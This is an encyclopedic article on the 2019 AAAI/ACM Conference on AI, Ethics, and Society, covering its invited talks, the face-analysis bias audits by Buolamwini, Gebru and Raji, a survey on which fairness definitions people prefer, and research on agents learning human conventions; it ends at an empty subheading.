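# AIES 2019: The Second AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

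## How the 2019 conference was set up and what its speakers said

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual conference on the moral, legal and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs it jointly with another scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The second edition took place at the Hilton Hawaiian Village in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019, as AAAI's own week-long research conference opened in the same hotel. A public panel took place at the University of Hawaii on the evening of 26 January. Researchers presented 69 papers at the conference, and a lawyer, an economist, a roboticist and a philosopher gave invited talks.

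### Why the two societies started the series

ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, helped found the conference series in 2017 "to fill a scientific void", its officers wrote in their annual report in the newsletter *AI Matters* (2019). In the announcement of the first edition, ACM SIGAI's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the organisers wrote that AI was spreading through daily life and that people were raising concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and the loss of jobs. They thought no single discipline could deal with these concerns, so they wanted computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists at one scientific meeting.

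Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people concerned want or value. It is difficult partly because of the way many such systems learn. An engineer writes a reward function, which scores each action the system takes in a given situation, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with the highest expected total score. Anything the engineer forgot to include doesn't affect that total, so a delivery robot that earns points only for speed gets no reward for going round a flower bed.

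Biased data is a problem in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably and how to measure and correct unfairness. Biased data can lead to unfair decisions even when nobody has misstated the goal. For example, if a bank trains a model to predict which applicants its loan officers would have approved, an accurate model will reproduce any prejudice the officers had.

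Long-term AI risk means possible large-scale harm from AI systems much more capable than those of 2019, or from a race to build them. The organisers left it out of their stated reasons for starting the conference, but they made it the topic of the most public session of the first edition, held in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018. This was the opening panel at Tulane University, open to anyone, on the "advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both presented papers at the conference, reported in *AI Matters* (2018) that the panel filled the auditorium and that registration sold out at more than 300 people. The organisers accepted 61 of the 162 papers submitted, or 38%, according to the acceptance table on the proceedings page of AIES (2019), which has no row for 2019.

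AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists value alignment as the subject of the opening paper session, followed by bias and fairness. Later the same day, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a paper on the rhetoric of an "AI race". Kuipers found the papers "all over the place", often with little connection to each other. He meant it kindly, because it reminded him of the first big AI conference he attended, in 1973, when that field was just as scattered and inspiring.

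### The call, the chairs and the sponsors

The organisers of the 2019 conference asked for papers by 5 November 2018 and promised decisions a month later. AIES's *Call for Papers* (2018) suggested thirteen topics. Several, such as "Fairness and transparency in AI systems", matched research already well under way in computer science. Others, like surveillance, work and the law, were more suited to lawyers and social scientists. A paper on long-term risk could fit under at least two topics, "Value alignment and AI safety", which was second on the list, and "Human-level AI".

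Papers could be up to six pages long, plus one page of references. Authors could add appendices, but reviewers were free to ignore them. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Authors had to state their main discipline on the first page, presumably so that the chairs could find a reviewer who knew its standards.

Computer scientists treat a conference paper as a finished publication, but some journals in other fields refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. The organisers therefore let authors print a one-page abstract with a link to the full text. Few seem to have done so. Only two of the 69 papers take up fewer than four pages, according to the page numbers in *AIES 2019* (2019), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The philosophers and economists may not have minded publishing in full, or those who did may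 have sent their work elsewhere.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, funded prizes of $1,500 for the best paper and $1,000 for the best student paper. According to AIES's *Awards* (2019), Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer won the main prize for a method that lets artificial agents learn the conventions of a group they are about to join. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini won the student prize for a study of what happened after biased commercial products were publicly named in an audit.

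AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists four programme chairs: Vincent Conitzer of Duke University for AI and computer science, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto for law and policy, Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University for philosophy, and Andrew McAfee of MIT for the economy. Only Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor edited the proceedings. Kristen Brent Venable and Emanuelle Burton chaired the student programme, which gave 23 students free registration, a travel grant and a poster slot. The reviewers ranged from Solon Barocas, who works on fairness, to Stuart Russell, one of the best-known computer scientists to take long-term risk seriously.

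The sponsors were just as mixed. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research and the consultancy PwC had backed the 2018 edition. Google, Facebook, Amazon, the US National Science Foundation and the Partnership on AI joined them in 2019. Most sponsors supplied a paragraph about themselves for the guide. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative wrote that it looks for technologies that could endanger civilisation and supports work to reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute argued that people learned to handle fire largely by making mistakes, and that planning ahead is the better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and "future strong artificial intelligence". Amazon and Facebook wrote about fairness, and Facebook mentioned Fairness Flow, an internal tool for measuring unintended bias in its models. Double-blind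 review limits what a sponsor can do for any particular paper, but it doesn't affect who decides to submit one.

### The panel and the invited talks

The public panel on 26 January, titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, had a tamer subject than the one in New Orleans. The panellists were to discuss what progress in AI means for society and how views of this differ around the world. AIES's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them: Yolanda Gil, the president of AAAI; Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and the academic director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics; and Dekai Wu, a computer scientist from Hong Kong. Peter Hershock, an Asian studies scholar at the East-West Center, moderated. The title no longer mentioned superhuman intelligence, but the subject probably still came up, since Price was on the panel.

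Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, opened the main programme with *How We Talk About AI (And Why It Matters)*. In the abstract printed in AIES's *Invited talks* (2019), he claimed that people already argue for or against particular government action through the words they choose. Someone who thinks of AI as a race that America must not lose will favour different policies from someone who thinks of it as a global project to which each nation can contribute. Campaigners say "killer robot" because they want limits on autonomous weapons. Calo also argued that "ethics" and "governance", words his hosts used, subtly suggest that government should have a smaller part in setting AI policy.

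*Attending the 2019 Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society Conference*, by Runya Liu, a member of an AI ethics group at Duke Kunshan University, gives a fuller account of what Calo recommended. As Liu heard it, Calo described regulation as a series of steps in which people form an ethical judgement, make laws based on it, and then change those laws to fit the way society uses the technology. In this account, developers at the large companies often had the ethical judgement, but society as a whole had too few laws. Liu saw a dilemma in this, because lawmakers hold back when they know too little about AI, yet any law they do pass may change how AI develops while they are still trying to understand it.

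In their welcome to the proceedings of AIES (2019), the programme chairs wrote that Calo's talk had highlighted the dangers of terms like "killer robot" and "arms races", which "may increase rather than decrease international cooperation". This looks like a slip, because the chairs were describing a danger and Calo's abstract contrasted the idea of a race with that of a shared global project. They most likely meant "decrease rather than increase", or wrote "cooperation" where they meant "competition". The printed wording could fit "killer robot", though, because Calo's own example was that the phrase helps to bring about limits on weapons, and a weapons treaty is a form of cooperation.

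His argument rests on examples, which show well that a word often implies a particular policy. They cannot settle whether the word influences the policy or politicians who already want the policy choose the word. If he was right about "ethics", though, the point had some force at a conference with that word in its name and several large technology companies among its sponsors.

Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who had also advised Microsoft for years, closed the first day with *Guiding and Implementing AI*, a talk on how an organisation can use AI fairly and still achieve its goals. She started from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what would change if someone acted differently. This matters for automated decisions because a model may predict very well which customers are about to leave a company and still be useless for deciding whom to offer a discount.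 The customers most likely to leave may be the ones no discount would keep.

Athey then turned to incentives. An organisation that uses AI has to decide what to reward, which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and who has the authority to make the final decision. She proposed designing the rewards of the human and the machine together. This makes choosing a reward function a kind of problem that economists know well, since firms have long had trouble with employees who do exactly what their bonus pays for. Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew on the same economics in a paper the next morning. Athey's framework takes the organisation's objective as given, though people outside the organisation may object to it.

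Anca Dragan, who ran a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the invited talk closest to value alignment, *Specifying AI Objectives as a Human-AI Collaboration Problem*. She said roboticists could already often get good behaviour from a robot by giving it an objective and some constraints. She thought a robot among people still had to coordinate with them while pursuing its objective, and somebody still had to get that objective right. Dragan had spent most of her career on coordination and had more recently come to think that choosing the objective was a collaboration too.

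Engineers usually write down a reward function, which the robot treats as definitive. Dragan proposed that the robot instead treat what people do as evidence about what they want. If someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, the push is information about the goal as well as a disturbance to correct. A person's answer to a question such as "this route or that one?" is also evidence, and so is the reward function itself, which the robot treats as a proxy for the goal, the engineer's best attempt at writing it down. The robot can also choose a movement because the person's reaction will be informative, and it can allow for the fact that people behave differently when they know they are teaching.

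All of this depends on the robot having a decent model of how people behave. If it mistakes an accidental nudge for an instruction, it will learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. Dragan's examples also involve a particular person, an end-user or an engineer, which is natural for a robot arm. It is much less clear whose corrections should count when a system ranks job applicants, and much of the work on fairness starts from that question.

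David Danks, who headed the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the last talk, *The Value of Trustworthy AI*. He observed that many people were calling for trustworthy AI but few explained what they meant. Danks argued that there are several kinds of trustworthiness and that the right one depends on a person's goals and how they interact with the system. Liu understood him to be describing two kinds. One is based on reliable behaviour, where a person expects the system to keep working because it has worked so far. The other is based on understanding the system's values and beliefs, or their equivalents in a machine. On this account, explanations and transparency are valuable only if they help to produce and maintain appropriate trust.

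The difference between the two kinds of trust matters when circumstances change. A long record of good driving on dry roads is weak evidence of how a system will drive on ice. Someone who knows what the system is trying to do and what it takes to be true has some basis for predicting what it will do in new conditions. Liu followed this up in a paper on autonomous weapons by Danks and Heather Roff and found a tension there. The better a weapon can learn and plan, the harder it is for a soldier to understand it well enough for the deeper kind of trust, yet that ability is the whole reason for building it.

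### What the papers were about

The chairs divided the accepted papers into 34 longer talks, in nine sessions, and 35 spotlight papers, whose authors each had about two minutes on stage before presenting a poster. The table below groups all 69 papers by the words of their titles in AIES's guide. Each title counts once, in the first row it fits.

| Theme | What the title has to name | Talks | Spotlights | Total |
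|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness, bias or discrimination in an automated system, or a standard measure of fairness | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Norms and values for machines | The morals, norms, conventions or alignment of an AI system | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Explanation | Explanations, interpretable models or "black boxes" | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Vehicles and weapons | Autonomous vehicles or lethal autonomy | 5 | 0 | 5 |
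| Everything else | | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| All papers | | 34 | 35 | 69 |

Fairness was the largest topic, with about a quarter of the programme. This count includes one paper whose title mentions only "equalized odds", a measure of fairness that requires a classifier to make each kind of error equally often in every group. It excludes a study of people's racial bias towards robots. Including papers on diversity and on justice in measurement would bring the total to 21. Most of the fairness papers were spotlights, but fairness was also the topic of the first session of full talks, which had been on value alignment a year earlier.

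Counting titles is crude and probably undercounts the second row. For example, Peysakhovich gave a talk on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. The subject is close to alignment, but the title mentions neither norms nor values. "Everything else" covers unrelated topics, such as satellite maps of informal settlements, chains of kidney donations, newspaper coverage of AI, and theories of parenting as a guide to raising machines.

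Only two titles contain the phrase "AI Alignment". Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell, one of whom was also a programme chair, wrote one of these papers together and the other with McKane Andrus. No title contains "existential risk", "superintelligence" or "safety", and "risk" occurs only in the title of a paper on heart disease. The closest paper to the topic of long-term risk was a spotlight paper by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts, who proposed to model an "AI bidding war" between competing developers.

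This is a small number of papers for a conference that had invited work on human-level AI and whose sponsors included two organisations worried about catastrophe. Perhaps few people who worked on such risks submitted anything, or reviewers rejected their papers, or they wrote about the same worries under more modest titles. The third explanation has some support, since both alignment papers deal with problems that would become more serious as systems become more capable.

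For 2020, new chairs revised the topics in AIES's *Call for Papers* (2019). They dropped "Human-level AI", merged value alignment with moral decision making, and added geopolitics, environmental costs and the question of when to ban or tax AI. The series later moved away from AAAI's main conference to its own dates in October. Its proceedings grew from 560 pages in 2019 to almost 3,000 in 2025, according to AAAI's *Archives* (2025). For the ninth edition, in Malmö in October 2026, AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists power, governance and political economy first among its topics. Further down, it lists control, alignment and "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems whose output people can no longer check unaided.

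## Fairness, audits of commercial systems and ethical principles

Raji and Buolamwini's prize-winning student paper followed up on Gender Shades, an algorithmic audit that Buolamwini had published with Timnit Gebru a year earlier. An algorithmic audit tests a system from outside by comparing its outputs for different groups of people.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini came to the subject by accident as a graduate student, while working on an art installation that let people move coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. The installation used a commercial face-tracking program that didn't work reliably for darker-skinned users. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she then tried commercial programs on photos of herself. Several times they detected no face, and when they detected one, they got her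 gender wrong.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well on either while failing on darker-skinned people. To build a better test set for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the top three types counted as darker. Women made up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

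In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The products could label a face in a photo only as "male" or "female", though the researchers acknowledged that gender is more complicated than this.

Overall, the programs mislabelled between 6.3% and 12.1% of the faces. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, on a task where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. For lighter-skinned men, no program's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for over 60% of each program's mistakes.

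The portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution, which could have explained this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its parliament published good portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman. Skin colour itself may still not be the cause. They suggested that it might be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the companies' training data.

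Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies first, much as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018 *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies, two weeks before Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper.

### The repeat test of August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the companies' current products on 21 August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm, neither of which the first audit had named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

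| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days from private notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 189 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | |

At the three named companies, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The overall error rate also fell, and results did not get worse for any group. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

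Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the Gender Shades audit had prompted the companies it named to act. They thought naming several companies at once had helped, because a company that sees a competitor fix its product feels pressure to fix its own.

The evidence for this is strongest in Microsoft's case. Microsoft presented its new version as a response to recent concerns about these groups and pointed readers to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had expanded the training data, collected more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier.

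IBM is a harder case. Its new version came out two weeks after the *New York Times* article, but Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT Media Lab that his team had been working on it for eight to nine months. He said it wasn't "specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions and benchmark. If his dates are right, the work began around the time of the first tests, half a year before IBM received the paper. Puri had an obvious reason to say that IBM had acted unprompted, but IBM could not have built a new model on half a million images in two weeks. At most, publicity hurried the release. IBM also improved the least of the companies.

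Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2017, so they may have improved as well. But to match even IBM's improvement, Amazon's program would have had to mislabel about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, roughly the error rate of random guessing, and Kairos's about 40%. The worst figure in the first audit was 34.7%. The named companies therefore probably did improve more, though with three companies in one group and two in the other, it is hard to say how much of that was due to the naming. Kairos also knew about the first audit, since its founder had responded to it in public.

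The companies may also have fitted their products to the test. The auditors had not shared their photo set, but their paper gave enough information for others to rebuild it, and IBM built a replica. A program tuned to official portraits might do much worse on pictures from a shop's security camera. Raji and Buolamwini recognised this problem and proposed testing the products on a separate balanced set.

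### What a confidence threshold does

IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, while Raji and Buolamwini reported 16.97%. Most of the difference probably comes from how each side counted. The program gives each answer a confidence score, and IBM counted only answers that scored above 99%, while the auditors accepted whichever label had the higher score.

Suppose a program mislabels 17 out of 100 women, and 15 of these mistakes and 25 of the correct answers have scores below 99%. If the tester excludes those 40 women, two mistakes remain among 60 women, and the error rate falls from 17% to about 3%. The program is no better than before, and the 40 excluded women no longer get an answer.

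The women left out are also unlikely to be a random sample. In the first audit, IBM's scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 75% upwards for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold therefore removes mostly faces from the group that the program handles worst. IBM's figure is useful to a customer who applies the threshold and has another way to handle the faces it excludes, but the auditors' figure is the right one for a customer who accepts every answer.

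### Amazon's objection and the reply

Amazon objected to the paper before the conference began. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, called it misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly argued that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, while police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon's Rekognition does both, but uses different technology and training data for each. Wood added that they had not stated a confidence threshold, although Amazon recommended 99% for police work, and that they had used a version older than Amazon's November 2018 update.

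Wood also said that Amazon had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. He said it had also searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold.

Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarised Buolamwini's long reply. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. She also said that customers often keep old versions and default settings, that a program can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test images for anyone to judge the result. A spokesperson for the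 sheriff's office in Washington County, one of Amazon's police customers, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". The office later added that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

Wood was right that a test of one function doesn't measure the other. His complaint about the version is weaker, because the auditors could hardly have tested a November update in August. The search among a million images means little for a Senegalese politician unless those images included many similar faces, because false matches are most likely between people who look alike. Wood also didn't say how many correct matches the program missed at that threshold.

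In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published better evidence on recognition, from tests of 189 algorithms. In verification, where a program decides whether two photos show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate. NIST did not test Amazon's Rekognition, so the results did not settle the argument about it. They did show that the problem went well beyond gender classification, and that a company could not assume that fixing one task had fixed the other.

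### From error rates to police sales

The debate soon moved from the accuracy of facial recognition to whether companies should sell it to the police at all. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent researchers, some of them at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling it to the police. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a US House committee, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police adoption until it had made rules for the technology.

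She also told the committee that accurate analysis can do harm. Journalists had reported that IBM used footage from New York police cameras to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone. A program that recognises dark skin perfectly would make racial profiling easier, so closing the gap in error rates can't be the only goal.

The three large American companies in the audits all changed their face-recognition policies in June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the market, Amazon stopped police use of its system for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it. The protests are more likely than the audits to have prompted these changes, because the audit results had been public for more than a year. Shareholders and civil rights groups had, however, been citing the audits' figures in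 letters to companies.

Raji and Buolamwini revised their paper for a wider audience in 2023 and were more cautious about audits like their own. A narrow audit puts pressure on a company where the problem is worst, but the company may then improve its system only for the groups and the task that the auditors chose. The fix can also cause harm. To make its data more varied, IBM had assembled a set of faces from Flickr photos, and the people in them had never agreed to the photos being used for face recognition.

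Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service, so two of the three companies named in 2018 have given up the function that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. The pauses did not apply to specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, and police forces kept buying from them. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Amazon still offers both facial analysis and face search, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. NIST was still publishing error rates for different groups in 2025, but it tests algorithms that developers submit, whereas Buolamwini and her colleagues chose which systems to test and did not need permission.

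### Which kind of fairness people prefer

The audits rested on the assumption that a fair program makes mistakes equally often in every group. This is a natural standard for labelling photos, but researchers disagree about what fairness requires in decisions about loans or jail. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because it tended to make different kinds of error for black and white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Mathematicians have since shown that some such definitions of fairness can't be satisfied at the same time, except in special cases.

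Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) surveyed Americans online about what counts as fair in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare*, with 200 people in a first experiment and 1,800 in a second. Respondents read about two applicants who had each asked for a $50,000 loan from a loan officer with only $50,000 to lend. Each respondent saw one of four pairs of repayment rates (55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%) and rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair).

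One option gave all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, and another split it equally. The third divided it in proportion to the repayment rates, so applicants with rates r₁ and r₂ received shares of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With rates of 70% and 40%, the first applicant gets about $31,800 and the second about $18,200.

The paper links these options to three definitions of fairness from computer science. "Calibrated fairness" requires each person's share to be proportional to their merit, so it allows only the third option. The rule that similar people should be treated similarly always allows an equal split. The rule against favouring a worse candidate over a better one allows all three options.

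The proportional split did best. In the first experiment, respondents rated it above the equal split for every pair of rates, and above giving everything to one applicant for the two pairs with closer rates. In the second experiment, respondents also learned that one man was white and the other black. They rated the proportional split above giving everything to one applicant for every pair, and above the equal split for all but the pair with the closest rates.

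Race did affect how respondents rated the other two options. When the rates were far apart, they thought it fairer to give everything to the stronger applicant than to split equally, but only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues took this as some support for affirmative action. The support is limited, because affirmative action is most controversial when the disadvantaged candidate has the weaker record, and here the black applicant had the stronger one.

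The preference for calibrated fairness is also less certain than it looks from the ratings. The proportional split lies between the other two, so people may have rated it highly because it is a compromise. Three of the six authors had helped to propose that definition in an earlier paper, though the study could have produced a result against it. Lenders seldom divide one loan between two strangers, and a court can't divide bail. None of the three definitions compares error rates between groups, so the survey has no bearing on COMPAS or the face-analysis audits.

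Few researchers have repeated the comparison. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the empirical literature, cites only one other study that compared formal definitions of fairness for loan decisions. According to the review, people also see algorithmic fairness as a bigger problem in some areas of life than in others, so a result about loans may not carry over to hiring or policing.

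### From principles to tensions

By 2019 technology companies, professional societies and public bodies had published many lists of ethical principles for AI. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and their Cambridge colleagues (2019) noted how much the lists overlapped. Nearly all included the principles that AI should serve the common good, avoid harm and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. The researchers could not tell whether the groups really agreed or had just read the same papers.

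"The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics: Towards a Focus on Tensions" draws on bioethics, where principles had guided doctors for decades. Even the strongest supporters of principles in that field accept that they aren't enough to settle a case. People who agree that a decision should be fair may mean different things by "fair", as the dispute over COMPAS shows. Many people agree on a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" because it doesn't commit them to anything specific. Principles also conflict with each other when people try to apply them.

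Whittlestone and colleagues took their example of a conflict from medicine. A committee of the UK House of Lords had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors do, and their developers can't necessarily give such an explanation. Under the committee's rule, some patients might die of conditions that these algorithms would have caught. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted people to state the conflict openly and decide how much explanation to give up for how much accuracy, and in which situations, rather than always put accuracy first.

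"The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics: Towards a Focus on Tensions" uses the word "tension" for any conflict between important values, even one that is only apparent. Some tensions are strict, so that more of one value always means less of the other, and someone has to choose. Others exist only because of current technology, and research may remove them. IBM's collection of Flickr photos illustrates a tension that could have been avoided. To make its product work for everyone, the company used people's faces without their consent. It could have paid volunteers instead, which would have taken more money and time but avoided the choice between fairness and privacy.

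One reply to the medical example is that explanation isn't valuable in the same way as health, because patients want it mainly to make their own decisions and catch mistakes. If a patient knows how often the algorithm is right and agrees to its use, an explanation may add little, and much of the conflict disappears. The reply is weaker when the algorithm is wrong about an unusual patient, since an explanation might have let the doctor notice the error. It still helps to sort out which tensions are real, which is part of what Whittlestone and colleagues were asking for.

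A more serious difficulty is that listing tensions doesn't resolve them any more than listing principles does. The authors said that strict trade-offs need a political process with wide public involvement, but said little about who should run it or what happens when the public disagrees. They also warned that principles can look like the result of a debate that hasn't happened yet. Calo made a similar complaint about the word "ethics", but the authors still hoped that better principles would end up in standards and law.

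They thought narrower principles were more useful, such as companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. The promises of June 2020 were of this kind, since an outsider can check much more easily whether a company sells face recognition to the police than whether it respects human dignity. Much of the later work on AI ethics went into guidelines and software tools for developers. A hospital can use these to learn how well an algorithm performs for each group of patients, but it still has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better diagnosis.

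## How machines might learn human conventions and rules

People follow far more rules than any list of principles includes. Few drivers think about why they keep to one side of the road, and few people could say how they learned what distance to keep from a stranger. An artificial agent that works among people would have to learn these rules from the people who already follow them. Two papers in one Honolulu session addressed this problem. The prize-winning paper dealt with conventions, which are useful because everyone follows the same one, and the other dealt with rules that seem to have no use.

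### Conventions and self-play

A convention is one of several workable ways for a group to coordinate. Driving on the left works well if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination game and each convention an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. For example, a driver in Britain who switches to the right risks a crash.

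Researchers often train agents by self-play, letting them interact with copies of themselves or with one another in simulation. This works very well for two-player games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the training finds. In a coordination game, it matters a lot. For example, simulated cars may learn to drive on the left without ever crashing, so their training scores wouldn't reveal the problem they would face in a country where everyone drives on the right.

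The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded actions without any reward. It can find the right convention but needs many recordings, because the agent must learn the whole task from them, including what to do in situations that nobody recorded.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined the two. In their method, each simulated agent tries to maximise

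J + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where J is the agent's expected reward. The sum runs over a small set of examples recorded in the real group, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action a in situation s. The number λ sets how much imitation counts. An agent that gives a recorded action a probability of 50% adds about −0.7 to the sum, while one that gives it 1% adds about −4.6, so agreement with the group pays. The formula printed in the paper adds the log-likelihood to a loss, the negative of the reward. Minimising it would push agents away from the recorded actions, which is clearly not what Lerer and Peysakhovich meant.

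All the simulated agents get this bonus, so the examples only need to tip the simulated society towards the real convention, and the agents learn the rest through ordinary practice. The method relies on the assumption that the real group has already settled into an equilibrium, in which everyone is doing the best they can given what the others do. A few glimpses of traffic are compatible with countless ways of driving, but very few of those are equilibria.

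The bonus itself could create a false convention. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that chooses the same. If the data force one agent to always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them would gain by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested reducing λ towards zero during training to prevent this. In their experiments they kept λ at 1 and saw no sign of the problem.

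They also proved a theorem about a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's strategy. A player starts with a random strategy, except that it takes the recorded action in situations covered by the data. Theorem 1 states that any starting point that would have led to the real convention without the data still does with the data. It also states that, for at least one situation, adding an example makes some starting points that would have led elsewhere lead to the real convention.

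The proof assumes that the turn-taking always converges, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply doesn't move further from it. The second assumption is plausible for driving, since every extra driver on the left is a reason to keep left. It would fail in a game where people do better by avoiding what others do. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks trained with a bonus, so the evidence for the actual method comes from experiments.

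### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

In the traffic experiment, ten agents moved around a grid, seeing only what was near them. They earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for colliding. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a newcomer to join nine drivers who had already settled on a side. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for it to learn which side to drive on and earn nearly as much as if it had trained with the group. An agent that only copied those 20 observations drove badly.

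In the language experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal, and a listener had to go there. The speaker could send any of 20 symbols. A code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and pairs trained separately almost never shared one. Copying alone was enough to train a speaker, who only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn how to move from wherever it is. With the combined method, fairly few examples were enough for either role.

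The third experiment used a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky. Two agents on an eight-by-eight grid could each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. Early in training, agents rarely reach the stag together, so they learn to collect plants and stop trying to hunt. Agents trained in the ordinary way never learned to hunt together. To get a partner that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train one with changed rewards. Given a moderate number of examples from hunters, agents trained with their method often learned to hunt in the original game, and they scored higher than agents trained together in the ordinary way.

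This is the most impressive of the three results, because training would not have found the convention without the data. But the "society" in every experiment was made up of other trained agents, whose behaviour was far more regular than people's. The convention also had to stay the same between the recording and the newcomer's arrival. And the agents in these games had no reason to cheat, whereas real drivers sometimes gain by pushing in.

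### Coordinating with strangers

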